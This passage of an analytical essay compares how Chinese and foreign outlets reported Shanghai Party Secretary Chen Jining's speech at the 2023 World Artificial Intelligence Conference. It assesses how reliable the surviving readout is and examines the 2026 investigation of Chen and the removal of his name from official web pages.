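|---|---|---|---|
| Wenhui Daily, 7 July | One long paragraph of summary in the surviving half | In Chen's last sentence | Named in a list of speakers |
| He, for China Daily, 6 July | Two sentences quoted | Musk's warning only | Six paragraphs |
| China Daily, 7 July | One sentence quoted | Musk's warning only | Three paragraphs |
| Shanghai Daily, on the Shanghai Information Office site, 6 July | Named and pictured, not quoted | None | His forecast about robots |
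| Li and colleagues, for Xinhua, 6 July | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned |
| CGTN, 6 July | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned |
| Huanqiu, 6 July | Not mentioned | Through Yann LeCun | First speaker covered |

Wenhui Daily, which comes under the city's party committee, arranged its report by rank. On the surviving page, Chen's remarks come first, then Xu's, then the names of twelve dignitaries and city leaders. One sentence names Musk and twelve other speakers and lists the subjects they covered, ending with governance and safety, but includes none of their opinions. The same issue had a feature on how industries could use large models, which is close to Chen's theme of empowering all industries. The feature opened with a remark by Ken Hu, Huawei's rotating chairman.

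China Daily, the main state newspaper in English, gave much more space to Musk than to Chen. Its second story gave Chen, Shanghai's Party Secretary, one sentence between two passages from Xu. Both stories discussed the risks of AI only in Musk's words. The central government's English website republished the second story, which reported that Musk wanted regulators to deal with superintelligence but not that Chen had asked for safety guidelines at the same ceremony.

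This was probably a matter of news value. Chen's sentence on safety consisted of phrases that officials use all the time, while Musk was famous and had given a quotable warning. Bloomberg put Musk in its headline too. Chen's "highland" slogan did appeal to editors. When Wang (2023) reworked China Daily's second story for the newspaper's Hong Kong edition on 17 July, the slogan moved into the headline, *Shanghai in limelight as AI 'highland'*.

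Shanghai Daily, the city's English-language newspaper, did not quote Chen. Its reporter listed him among the leaders who attended, and took their presence as a sign of the city's determination to develop AI. Only a photo caption indicates that he spoke. Huanqiu left out the officials and covered scientists and company founders instead. Andrew Yao, for example, said that the next major goal after large language models was a robot with sight, hearing and other senses that could learn new skills in any environment.

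Some of the articles also borrowed from one another. *CBN Friday Special丨WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC* (Li Yingliang, 2023), a digest in the 21st Century Business Herald, has nearly the same headline as He's story and repeats some of its opening sentences word for word. The number of articles therefore doesn't reliably show how many reporters listened to Chen.

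### How reliable is the readout?

Writers usually produce a speech readout by cutting the speaker's prepared text down to its main points. If the speaker is a senior official, the official's office or the propaganda department normally approves the readout before newspapers print it. Wenhui Daily does not explain on its page how it produced this one.

The same page of Wenhui Daily carries Xinhua's account of Premier Li Qiang's meeting with economists on 6 July. As in the newspaper's report of Chen's meeting with AI experts, the guests get far less space than the leader. Xinhua gives Li's remarks three paragraphs but merges the views of the eight economists it names into one optimistic statement of what "everyone" thought, though they are unlikely to have agreed so closely.

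The surviving part of the summary of Chen's speech is a little over 300 Chinese characters long, or about a minute and a half read aloud. The subject of its first sentence is "we", which suggests that the writer worked closely from the text of the speech. The other three sentences have no subject, and each begins with *jianchi* ("adhere to"). Chinese officials do speak in such patterns, so Chen may have said the sentences in roughly this form, but whoever summarised the speech may equally have shortened longer ones.

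The paragraph also does not name its speaker. Chen's name would have appeared on the front page, where the report began, and the next name in the text is Xu's. The paragraph can still be attributed to Chen, because the two China Daily stories both credit its opening sentence to him and nothing in the text suggests a change of speaker before Xu.

The China Daily stories are less helpful for Chen's exact words. In the Chinese sentence, Chen promises greater efforts on both the healthy development of AI and the "Shanghai highland". The first story, by He, puts the first half in quotation marks, adds "in the future" and omits the highland without marking the cut. The second keeps the highland but changes "greater efforts" to "stronger efforts" and the speaker's "we" to "the city of Shanghai". Both are loose translations despite the quotation marks, so neither is reliable as a verbatim record.

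It is unclear whether China Daily and Wenhui Daily reported the speech independently. He's story went online, or was last updated, at 4:11 pm on the day of the ceremony, so He cannot have copied the sentence from the next morning's newspaper. But both outlets may have worked from the same official handout. If so, their agreement confirms only what was in the handout, and Chen could have departed from it on stage.

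The readout is good enough for most purposes. It is strong evidence of the position the city wanted to publish under Chen's name, and fairly good evidence of the subjects he raised. It is poor evidence of his tone, his examples or how long he spent on each subject, and the absence of a topic proves very little about whether he mentioned it. Three reports include at least part of the sentence about promoting AI, but the sentence on safety and ethics comes from Wenhui Daily alone. That sentence is probably genuine, since a Shanghai newspaper had no obvious reason to invent such a conventional statement and good reason to report the Party Secretary correctly.

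### The investigation

On 24 November 2026, Xinhua announced in two sentences that Chen was under investigation for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this phrase as a common euphemism for corruption. The investigating bodies were the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which enforces party rules, and the National Commission of Supervision, a state agency that investigates public officials. The authorities gave no details. Reuters could not reach Chen for comment, and it was unclear whether he had been allowed a lawyer.

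This is an allegation, and neither body had announced a finding. Reuters added that if Chen goes to trial, a court will almost certainly convict him, because the party controls the courts. A conviction would therefore be weaker evidence of guilt than one from an independent court. The last Shanghai Party Secretary to come under investigation, Chen Liangyu in 2006, received an 18-year sentence in 2008 for corruption.

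Neither the Reuters report nor ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions AI. Both treat the case as part of Xi Jinping's long anti-corruption campaign. Chen is the fourth sitting Politburo member to fall since 2025, after the generals He Weidong and Zhang Youxia and the provincial party secretary Ma Xingrui.

People who follow Chinese politics closely did not know the reason either. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, wrote that "we have no idea what got him in trouble" and called the news a surprise, because recent rumours had been about the party secretary of Chongqing. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, suggested a possible link to the party congress due in autumn 2027, where they expect Xi to seek another term. On that theory, Xi may be removing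 people who could challenge him, which is consistent with Chen's standing. CNN's report, Zhuang (2026), *Key Chinese Communist Party figure placed under corruption probe*, described him as one of Xi's potential heirs, and Reuters noted that observers had considered him a good candidate for the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. But the theory is a guess about motive, and nobody has published evidence for it.

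Shanghai's leaders responded quickly with a late-night meeting, and the next morning the city's official party newspaper, Jiefang Daily, reported on its front page that they had pledged "absolute loyalty to the party".

### The removal of official pages

CNN reported that posts mentioning Chen had disappeared from the Shanghai government's websites after the announcement. On 27 November the South China Morning Post described officials working into the early hours to remove his name from government websites and other official material. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported that his CV was also gone from the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he had been president. It is not clear whether any of the missing pages concerned the 2023 speech.

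An earlier case suggests that such removals can be incomplete. In late July 2023, China's top lawmaking body dismissed the foreign minister, Qin Gang. Hotham (2023) found that a search for Qin's name on the foreign ministry's website produced no results the next morning, and that old articles about his diplomatic appearances returned an error message. However, his name still appeared on the websites of the State Council, the commerce ministry and state media. China Media Project's *China's foreign minister is removed and erased* (2023) found that some of the ministry's deleted press releases were still available from People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. If Chen's case is similar, a page missing from a Shanghai government website may survive in a newspaper or on a national site.

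Copies of all three reports that contain Chen's words survive. The copy of He's story comes from China Daily's own site, and the copy of the newspaper's second story comes from the central government's site, so neither depends on a Shanghai government website. The third report is page 3 of Wenhui Daily's digital edition. That page names Chen only once, in its account of his tour of the exhibition, so a reader searching for his name could easily miss that the paragraph at the top is his speech.

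Shanghai Daily's story is more exposed to removal because the Shanghai Information Office's copy was on a city government website. A stored version from May 2025 preserves the text and the caption naming Chen, but it predates the investigation by 18 months and does not show whether the page is still online. The reports from Xinhua, CGTN and Huanqiu never mentioned Chen, so officials looking for his name would have had no reason to remove them.

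The most important gap in the record is Wenhui Daily's front page, which carried the first half of the readout. Digital newspaper archives can lose pages for ordinary technical reasons, and there is no evidence that anyone deleted this one because of the investigation. A library that kept the print issue of 7 July 2023 should have the missing half.
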